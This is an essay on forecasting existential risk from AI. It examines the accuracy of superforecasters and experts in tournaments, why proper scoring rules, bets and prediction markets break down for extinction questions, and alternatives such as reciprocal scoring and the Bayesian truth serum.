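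Unlike with AI, both groups expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

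Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament.

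But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. They are less useful for forecasting extinction caused by AI. This has never happened, so assuming no change gives a probability of zero, and there is no trend to extend.

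Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average participant above roughly 84% of the others. The medians may have been more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence is weak, and they were not more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The gain from taking the median is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one person's forecast on questions like these, but it doesn't help to choose between two groups whose medians differ by a factor of eight.

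### Were the better forecasters more worried?

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. For every risk, the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero and not statistically significant. A clear correlation would have been some reason to trust the most accurate participants' view of AI risk.

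A correlation near zero in the data doesn't rule out a real link. One difficulty is the number of people, since a small sample can produce a weak correlation by chance. The other is that a few dozen questions measure skill poorly, and most people answered only some of them. If luck accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, the correlation with their views on risk will look weaker than it is. The formula is:

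observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability)

Here reliability is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill. The correlations of 0.58 and 0.26 that Zhu and colleagues found between people's accuracy in two surveys are estimates of reliability, so they give a rough idea of what to expect. The table shows how strong a true correlation would have to be for a study to have an 80% chance of finding it, using the usual 5% test of significance:

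| Reliability of accuracy scores | All 169 participants | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no luck at all) | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

With all 169 participants, the tournament would probably have detected a fairly strong correlation between forecasting accuracy and concern about existential risk, but it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2. Among the AI experts alone, it could have missed a correlation of almost any size. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that everyone answered enough questions to get a score.

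There may also have been little difference in accuracy to find. Karger compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and their median forecasts for the next few years were very similar. When two groups make the same forecasts, the outcomes can't favour either one, however many questions resolve. In 2024 Karger already expected muddled results for this reason. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and superforecasters and experts differ more clearly on at least one of them. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

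### A forecast about mathematics

LEAP, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, is another test of how well experts foresee AI progress. Its panel is broader than the XPT's. In 2025 it included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts also disagreed less than the XPT might suggest. On questions about AI progress, the institute found no significant difference between the two groups in 69% of cases, and where they did differ, superforecasters usually expected less progress.

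LEAP asked experts for the probability that by 2040 AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the hardest problems in mathematics. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

To resolve the question, someone has to judge what counts as substantial help. If it resolves yes, the median forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, the lowest quarter of forecasts score 0.49 or worse, and the highest quarter score 0.04 or better. If it resolves no, the median forecast scores 0.36, the lowest quarter 0.09 or better, and the highest quarter 0.66 or worse. Worried and unworried people in the XPT mostly gave similar short-run forecasts, but either outcome on this question clearly favours some experts over others.

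### What faster progress means for the risk

People who underestimated AI progress should probably raise their estimates of the risk, at least for the next few decades. An AI system can't escape human control or design a virus until it is capable enough, and systems that capable now seem likely to arrive sooner than most forecasters thought in 2022.

The medians in the follow-up survey suggest that the superforecasters would raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070. That is still only half of the AI experts' estimate, which did not assume that AGI would arrive. To reach the experts' figure, the superforecasters would also have to change their minds about what happens once AGI exists.

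None of the 38 resolved questions shows whether they should. An olympiad medal is evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but very little evidence of whether companies can control a more capable system or how governments will react to a near miss. The climate results give the sceptics some support, because forecasters overestimated how quickly promising technologies would become cheap and widespread, and a catastrophe may depend on how people use AI as well as on its test scores. But the comparison is weak, since AI spreads as software and doesn't need the pipes and factories that hydrogen does.

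The very small forecasts look the most doubtful. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, which leaves almost no room for the possibility that they misunderstood the technology. If there was a 1% chance that they had badly misjudged it, and the risk by 2030 in that case was 0.1%, that possibility alone would add a risk of one in 100,000, ten times their whole estimate. Given the olympiad result, the chance of such a misjudgement seems higher than 1%.

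## Why do ordinary scoring rewards fail for catastrophe?

The XPT's organisers paid for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030, but not on extinction by 2100. Promising such a payment would have done little good, even with a proper scoring rule.

### A payment in 2100

Suppose an organiser promises to pay £1,000 × (1 − Brier score) in 2100. An expert's first guess at the risk is 10%, but a week of research would bring it down to 3%. If the research is sound, reporting 10% instead of 3% costs the expert an average of (0.10 − 0.03)² of the maximum reward, or £4.90. Money invested at 5% a year after inflation grows 37-fold between 2026 and 2100, so £4.90 in 2100 is worth 13p today. To make the week's research worth £500 today, the organiser would have to raise the maximum reward to about £3.8 million.

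The delay divides every possible reward by 37, so an honest report still has the highest expected reward. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the same is true when the organiser might never check the answer. For example, forecasters asked whether ten studies will replicate still do best by answering honestly about all ten, even if researchers may repeat only one. But the delay leaves the expert with no financial reason to do the research.

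Delay distorts forecasts when one answer would arrive much sooner than the other. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The forecaster expected to earn a lot of points if the answer was yes. A no would take years, and the forecaster said, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

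A short formula shows how far this can shift a forecast. Let p be the forecaster's belief, and let w₁ and w₀ be how much they value a given reward if the event happens and if it doesn't. With a reward based on the Brier score, their best report is:

best report = p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀)

If w₁ and w₀ are equal, the best report is p. Someone who believes the probability is 10%, but values a reward for a late "no" half as much as one for a "yes", does best to report 18%. If they don't care about the late reward at all, they do best to report 100%.

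### No payment after the disaster

With extinction, the missing reward is the one for a yes. Nobody will pay a forecaster after humanity is extinct, so w₁ is zero and the best report is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. If r is the reported probability, the expected reward is:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = (1 − p)(1 − r²)

The forecaster can't change 1 − p, and 1 − r² is largest when r is zero.

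Logarithmic scoring, another proper rule, has the same problem. It rewards a forecaster with the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened: ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The table gives the expected rewards for someone who believes the risk is 10%:

| Reported probability | Brier reward, always paid | Brier reward, paid only if there is no disaster | Logarithmic reward, always paid | Logarithmic reward, paid only if there is no disaster |
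|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.900 | minus infinity | 0 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | −0.325 | −0.095 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.675 | −0.693 | −0.624 |

Under both rules, a forecaster who believes the risk is 10% expects the highest reward from reporting 10% if the organiser always pays, but from reporting 0% if the organiser pays only when there is no disaster. The change is greatest for logarithmic scoring. Its penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is normally unlimited, but nobody would be left to impose it after an extinction.

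In a more ordinary example from Lehmann, a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. The employee can collect only if the firm survives, so answering zero earns the most. Reputation creates the same incentive, since if an expert says there is no risk of extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to hold the error against them.

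The temptation to lie is small, though. With a maximum reward of £1,000, an expert who believes the risk is 3% would gain only 87p on average by reporting zero, and most experts would probably rather be honest. The larger problem is again that experts have no financial reason to put in effort. An expert who spends a month working out whether the risk is 0.1% or 3% earns nothing extra for it, and would earn slightly less by reporting the result than by reporting zero.

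Most forecasters would survive a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, as in the LEAP surveys, but the organisers might not be able to pay them, or the money might buy little. If a forecaster believes the probability is 10% and values a reward after such a disaster half as much as the same reward without one, they maximise their expected value by reporting 5.3%.

### A score that rewarded exaggeration

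Real platforms have also accidentally given unequal weight to the two outcomes. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the score used on CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open was not proper. The platforms averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the life of a question, and the question closed early if the event happened.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. So w₁ is 1 and w₀ is 2/52, and the best report for the first two weeks is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. (Sempere and Lawsen also give a case in which someone who believes 1% should report 99.86%. By their own formula it should be about 88%.)

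They found a pattern like this in forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the early forecasts seemed too high. They doubt that anyone inflated them on purpose, and a single question is weak evidence. An organiser can easily remove the fault by giving each day's forecast the same weight whether or not the question closes early. But the example shows that a reasonable-looking adjustment can spoil a proper scoring rule.

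### How many questions would separate 0.1% from 3%?

Even if forecasters were certain to be paid, the reward would depend mostly on luck. This is because a forecaster who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.1% chance and one who gives it 3% will probably both see no extinction. To find out which of them judges such risks better, we would need many independent questions on which they disagree in the same way. If 3% is right, the chance that none of n events happens is 0.97ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 99. But with 99 questions, there is also a 9% chance that at least one event happens even if 0.1% is right. If we instead favour the 3% forecaster only when two or more events happen, we need about 160 questions to keep the chance of picking the wrong forecaster below 5% in both cases.

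The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| The two forecasts | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 3% | 160 |
| 0.38% and 3% (the XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100) | 210 |
| 1% and 3% | 520 |
| 0.01% and 0.1% | 6,300 |

These numbers are much smaller than the 80,000 questions needed to tell apart Narayanan and Kapoor's two imaginary forecasters, who disagreed on only one question in a hundred. But they are still unattainable, because there is only one question about extinction by 2100. Asking about 210 other unlikely events would measure skill at forecasting those events instead. If many of them concerned AI, one surprise could settle several questions at once, and 210 would not be enough.

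### Prizes for the best forecaster

Many tournaments reward only the top few forecasters, which is cheaper and attracts more attention than paying everyone. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two people competing for one prize on a single question. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, so they now think they have an 80% chance of winning.

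A prize like this can push forecasts of an unlikely catastrophe down or up. If you believe the chance is 3% and your only rival says 1%, you do best to say 0.5%, which wins if nothing happens, and you think that is 97% likely. But if 99 rivals all say zero, saying zero too gives you about a 1% chance of the prize. If you say 50% instead, you win outright if the catastrophe happens, which you think has a 3% chance, assuming the prize could still be paid.

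Some forecasters do tailor their answers to beat their rivals. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict US college basketball results said the winning entry was based partly on a model of what other competitors would submit. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and has 30 rivals. In a contest with five questions, answering honestly gave this forecaster a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three, and distorting two answers raised it to 17.3%. Luck mattered far more than either strategy, since picking three winners at random would have given everyone a chance of almost 10%.

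Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They instead draw the winner by lottery, with better chances for better scores. With two people, each person's chance of winning could be ½ × (1 + own reward − rival's reward), where the reward is 1 minus the Brier score. The person who believes 80% would then expect to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.4% by saying 95%. The prize for a single question goes almost at random, so Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each of many questions and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

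Having many questions in an ordinary contest doesn't always make honest forecasting the best strategy, though organisers often assume it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows far more than the rest and does better by moving towards the others' forecasts, however many questions there are.

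Suppose a contest has 100 questions, and the expert knows that one answer to each has a 90% chance of being right. Everyone else always says 50%, which gives them an average Brier score of 0.25. If the expert honestly says 90%, they lose if more than 30 of the likelier answers turn out wrong. If they say 70%, their expected score is worse, but they lose only if more than 40 turn out wrong. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely in this example, so honesty barely lowers the expert's chance of winning.

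Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters in a contest will report close to what they believe if each thinks they have a roughly even chance of winning and is unsure about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. Each extra bit of accuracy then adds about the same amount to their chance of winning, so they do best by aiming for accuracy. With several good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, and exaggerating again improves their chance of winning. Questions about very unlikely events don't fit these conditions well, because everyone is nearly sure of the outcomes.

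### Bets on doomsday

A sceptic could pay a pessimist before the end of the world, since nobody can pay them afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, made such a bet in early 2017. Caplan describes the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface then.

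Someone who receives $100 and expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − p breaks even when p is 50%. It is therefore tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 was more likely than not and that Caplan thought the opposite. But $100 in 2017 is worth more than $100 in 2030. If money earns an interest rate of i after inflation for T years, the break-even probability is:

p = 1 − (1 + i)ᵀ / 2

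At an interest rate of 5%, the break-even probability of catastrophe for Caplan's bet is only 6%. Caplan describes it as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway.

Greg Colbourn, who also expects an AI catastrophe, has since accepted two bets with the same two-for-one repayment. Vasco Grilo describes the first in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, and Caplan (2026) describes the second in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

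| Bet | Paid now | Time until repayment | Yearly interest if the world survives | Break-even probability of doom if money earns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | Under 4 years | Over 19% | About 40% |

The odds look identical in all three bets, but Colbourn's are much stronger evidence of pessimism. We still can't infer a probability from them. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that Colbourn should have taken out an ordinary loan, which also never has to be repaid if everyone dies and would cost far less than 21% a year. Anyone who can get such a loan should prefer it to the bet, however likely they think doom is. Grilo replied that a real pessimist should take the cheap loans first and then the bet as well. Colbourn had no stable income,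 so couldn't get a bank loan, and said the main motive for the bet was to show how serious the concern was.

The odds a sceptic will accept also depend on trust. Grilo thinks the risk of extinction is about one in ten million a year, so his main concern was whether Colbourn would repay. Because he could earn a 5% return elsewhere, Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment for the bet to be worthwhile, and he expected 90%. The share of the repayment a sceptic expects is the chance that the world survives multiplied by the chance that the pessimist then pays, so we can't tell from the odds alone which of the two the sceptic doubts.

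Collateral would deal with the trust problem but make the bet pointless. A pessimist who receives $100 and locks away $200 to guarantee repayment has less to spend before the catastrophe than without the bet. The money has to be useful before then, and how useful it is varies from person to person. Grilo's €10,000 went to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Colbourn thought it would do more good there now than twice as much in 2028. Someone with nothing urgent to spend it on might refuse the same bet while thinking doom just as likely.

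### What market prices measure

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents normally suggests a probability of 3%, but this doesn't work for extinction. *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With* shows that, for traders who care only about outcomes in which they can collect, the break-even price is the probability of the event given that humanity survives, which is zero for extinction. The essay suggests this is largely why the biggest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, don't offer a market on extinction. Manifold, which uses play money, does offer one, but a user of the forum LessWrong writing as Scrooge McDuck says its prices behave more like opinion polls, since nobody can win by betting on extinction.

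Survival also affects the prices of contracts on related events. Suppose an AI treaty has a 50% chance of being signed this year, and the chance of extinction this year is 10% overall but 5% if the treaty is signed. The break-even price of the treaty contract is then 50 × 0.95/0.90, or about 53 cents.

Interest rates distort prediction-market prices even when nobody's survival is in doubt. Polymarket let people bet on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months the price of "No" was around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, explain that a buyer at that price earned about 4.2% but had to lock up the money for most of the year. They describe a market price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Near-certain contracts tended to sell for less the longer they had to run, and correcting for this discount shrank that tendency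 by 48% to 88%. At 4% a year, a dollar certain to be paid in 2100 is worth about 5 cents today.

*Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year?* (2025) proposes that some people who paid 3 cents for "Yes" were betting that other traders would need cash, not that the Second Coming would happen. Just before the 2024 US election, the price of a Kamala Harris victory in safely Republican states such as Kentucky rose from about 0.3 cents to 1.5 cents. Her chances there hadn't improved, but people who had bet against her wanted their money back for other bets.

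Prediction markets tend to overprice unlikely events when traders must wait a long time to be paid. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 3 cents. A trader who thinks the probability is 5% can buy "Yes" for 3 cents and expect to gain 2 cents, a return of 67%. A trader who thinks it is 1% must pay 97 cents for "No" to expect the same 2 cents, a return of about 2%. If the contract runs for ten years, the second trader would do better with a savings account, so the price stays too high. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that real markets overpriced unlikely events when contracts had a long time to run, but that prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end.

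Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on at least some of the money tied up in bets. The effect on long-running markets can't be measured yet, so Maresca (2026) simulated it with language models as traders in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Lengthening a market from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, much less than Page and Clemen had found. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Real traders may behave differently, and two years is much shorter than 74 years. Interest can compensate traders for a long wait, but a trader who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to collect it.

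## Can forecasters be scored against one another instead of the outcome?

An organiser who can't wait until 2100, or can't pay anyone after an extinction, can still score forecasters against one another and pay them now. But this weakens the incentive to be honest. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is each forecaster's best strategy whatever the others report. When the reward depends on other people's answers, honesty is at best an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. Lehmann therefore advises against such rewards whenever the organiser can check the outcome.

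### Closeness to the group

The simplest way to score forecasters against one another is to reward them when their answers match. In 2004, Von Ahn and Dabbish used this method in a computer game that showed two players the same picture and gave them points for typing the same word. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The game rewards common knowledge and gives experts a reason to hide what else they know.

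Proxy scoring compares each person with the group's average instead of with one partner. The organiser takes an ordinary scoring formula and puts the average where the outcome would go. If r is a person's report and m is the average of everyone else's reports, the reward could be:

reward = 1 − (r − m)²

If the other forecasters average 4%, a report of 4% scores 1 and a report of 10% scores 0.9964. Forecasters don't know the others' average when they answer, so each one's best report is the average they expect. This matches their own belief only if they have no reason to think the others will average higher or lower than that belief.

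If forecasters are scored on how close they come to the group's average, someone guessing the length of an unfamiliar river may score best by giving their own estimate. Other people's errors should partly cancel out, so the average is probably close to the true length, and the person's best guess is the same for both. But an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and knows that most of the group says about 1% scores best by saying 1%.

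Lehmann says forecasters do best by being honest if everyone else is honest and each person thinks the average is a better estimate than their own. But anyone who knew the rough average and thought it better would already have adopted it. So the second condition fails for people who have looked at the disagreement and kept their own view, as many experts on AI risk have.

### Predicting a separate panel

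In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring forecasters with good track records against one another. The organiser divides them into two separate teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The reward falls with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. If you know the other team are excellent forecasters who are trying hard, the best way to predict their answer should be to work out the right one.

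Scoring forecasters against one another can produce more than one stable outcome. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. If all of them say 500 million, nobody gains by switching, because a different answer loses the prize. The same is true if they all say 100 million or all say 0, and saying 0 takes no work.

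Suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling. She will say 500 million, so they can win only by saying the same, which rules out the two lower-effort outcomes. The argument works for any number of forecasters, even if they don't know which one is diligent. But it requires a prize large enough to be worth the work, and it assumes that everyone who does the modelling reaches the same answer.

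The argument also depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Karger and colleagues recommend a reward based on the other team's median, but one diligent person has little effect on a median. If eleven people on a team of twelve say 0, the median is 0, and the other team does best to say 0 too. Being lazy remains the best strategy until most of the team is diligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) makes a similar point about ability, arguing that if a tournament has many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict a weak answer and everyone will converge on it.

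The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is a bigger problem for AI. Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT remained far apart after months of debate, so the answer that scored best under reciprocal scoring would depend on who was on the other team. It would be about 0.38% if that team were superforecasters and about 3% if they were AI experts.

### Why a forecaster might not report their belief

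Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters who think the other team is biased a reason to copy the bias. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to expect a bias from people with strong records on many subjects. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2021, because the XPT's superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI's progress at the mathematical olympiad. If forecasters had been scored against a superforecaster panel, someone who expected the gold medal and knew how sceptical superforecasters were would have done best to report a very low probability.

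Most people also care about being right, and the paper includes this in a simple model. If α is how much a forecaster cares about the truth and π is how much they care about the prize, their best report is:

best report = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

In the model, a forecaster's own estimate equals the one they expect from others, because everyone receives unbiased information and has no reason to expect others to differ. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 3%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth would do best to report (3% + 3 × 1%) / 4, or 1.5%.

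Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who finds a useful article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, whoever finds it must persuade enough teammates to move the median. Some of the most relevant facts about AI may also be confidential. If only employees of one company have seen how an unreleased model behaves, a large team of outsiders has no better chance of finding out than a small one.

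Forecasters may also be lazy. The paper's remedies are to recruit people who care about their reputation, make everyone contribute visibly to discussions, and have outside judges reward the best written explanations. These are sensible, but they rely on incentives other than the score, which gives forecasters hardly any reason to make an effort when probabilities are small. With a maximum reward of £1,000 and a panel median of 0.38%, someone who reports 3% loses only 69p.

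An organiser can reward fine distinctions between very small probabilities more easily when scoring forecasters against the panel's median than against the outcome. The median is a number like 0.38%, not a 0 or a 1, so the organiser can penalise forecasters for the ratio between their report and the median. A report of 3% would then count as an eightfold miss. In a 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues list choosing scoring rules that reward such distinctions as one of ten unsolved challenges.

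Two friends on opposite teams could agree to report the same number. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, reading people's reasoning, and comparing each forecaster with several teams or with randomly chosen members of them. But people can also coordinate without talking. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with others'. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, while people on a fixed fee told the truth more often. The game made this easy because it had only two possible reports and many rounds, and a tournament with one round would be harder to exploit. Still, forecasters who wanted to match strangers on AI extinction without doing any work could all pick a famous number, such as the 5% from the 2023 survey.

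### Does it make people more accurate?

Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Each person forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in Sydney, and gave five percentiles for each. They were randomly divided into three groups. Members of the first could win $100 for being among the five closest to the actual results. Members of the second could win it for being among the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. Members of the third were told that five random people would get the money.

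The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the average error of the group with no reward for accuracy. Lower is better. (Even that group's median is below zero, because a few terrible forecasts raised its average.)

| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
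| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, the median forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring forecasters against the outcome. On the second measure it did slightly worse, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. On both measures, it did better than offering no reward.

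The second measure is a poor one, though, because it favours narrow ranges whether or not they are justified. It adds up the squared distances between the result and each of the five percentiles, so a forecaster would do best to give the same number five times. The people scored against the results typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, which could explain their small advantage.

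The main result is also less certain than the medians suggest. Measured by average error instead, accuracy improved by 0.18 with Brier scoring and 0.12 with reciprocal scoring, a gap of 0.06 with a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Reciprocal scoring may have been just as good as Brier scoring, or it may have lost most of the benefit.

Lehmann's criticism is more serious. The participants were predicting superforecasters, whom the organisers were scoring against the real results, whereas people in reciprocal scoring normally predict another group like themselves. Participants could reasonably assume that such a panel would be close to the truth, and closer than they were, so they had a stronger reason to be honest. The instructions also told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people try harder and forecast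 better when they have to match a panel they trust, but it doesn't show that two panels of equals will forecast honestly when scored against each other, particularly if they suspect each other of bias.

The second study did use two panels of equals. In the summer of 2020, 22 forecasters with excellent records worked in two teams for two weeks. They forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, then repeated the forecast assuming the adoption of each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. They used the difference between the forecasts to estimate how many lives each would save. No outcome could confirm these estimates, because the country couldn't both adopt a policy and not adopt it.

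The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save none in 2020.

Agreement between the teams shows that the method gives stable answers, but both teams could be wrong. Some later research supports their ranking, for example by finding that limits on large gatherings did little. Other studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the teams' ranking implies. Astral Codex Ten gives little weight to such comparisons anyway, because forecasters could match the research by finding the best paper and repeating its results.

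The teams' forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were poor. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams' agreement with one another gave no sign of these errors. The scoring method may not be to blame, since these are two results from one pandemic and no comparison group was scored against the outcome.

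Afterwards, 12 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. A 15% difference hardly matters when the forecast is 280,000 deaths, but on AI extinction, a forecaster's belief and the median they expect could easily differ by a factor of ten.

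### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method in which people give their own answer and predict the share of people who will give each possible answer. People are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, not simply for agreeing with the majority.

The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers AI very dangerous will usually expect that view to be more common than a sceptic would. So the worried person should expect their true answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and a sceptic should expect the same of the sceptical answer.

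Let x be the share of people who gave an answer, g the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y the respondent's own prediction of it. With equal weight on the two parts, a respondent's score is:

score = ln(x / g) for the answer they gave + the sum of x × ln(y / x) over all the answers

The first part rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second part is zero if the respondent predicted the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

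Suppose 100 experts say whether the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 40% of the group will say yes. The other sixty say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 26.4%. An expert who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.264), or 0.416, for the answer and loses nothing for the prediction, because it was exactly right.

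| Answer | Share who gave it | Geometric mean of predictions | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26.4% | 0.416 | 0 | 0.416 |
| No | 60% | 71.3% | −0.173 | −0.105 | −0.277 |

The minority scores better here because more people hold its view than the group expected. This is an advantage over proxy scoring, where an expert in the minority does better by hiding their opinion.

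Honest answers maximize a forecaster's expected score only if the group is large, the others answer honestly, and everyone started with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and changed those beliefs in the same way after forming their own view. AI experts are unlikely to have started with the same beliefs. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. If the 40 experts who said yes had predicted 70% agreement instead of 40%, their total score would have fallen from 0.416 to zero, even though their opinion of AI was the same.

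Lehmann's review describes a clear failure of the truth serum, which Zhou and colleagues used to score experts' forecasts of energy prices. Experts who expected an increase of 11% to 25% or of more than 50% scored well, but those who expected 26% to 50% lost points. No belief about future prices would justify scoring the middle range worse than the ranges on both sides of it.

The truth serum's formula is also hard to explain, so organisers usually just tell people that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and finds that it produces a small but fairly reliable gain in accuracy. When Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and paid them extra for heads, people exaggerated less if told that the truth serum rewarded honesty. But they were responding to the promise, and might have done the same whatever formula was used.

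Weaver and Prelec provide better evidence from an experiment in which they showed people their scores without promising that honesty would raise them. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and they claimed to know fewer of the invented names as the experiment went on. They seem to have learned that bluffing lowered their scores. Lehmann considers this weak evidence, and admitting that you don't recognise a name is also much easier than estimating the risk of extinction.

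### Markets that resolve themselves

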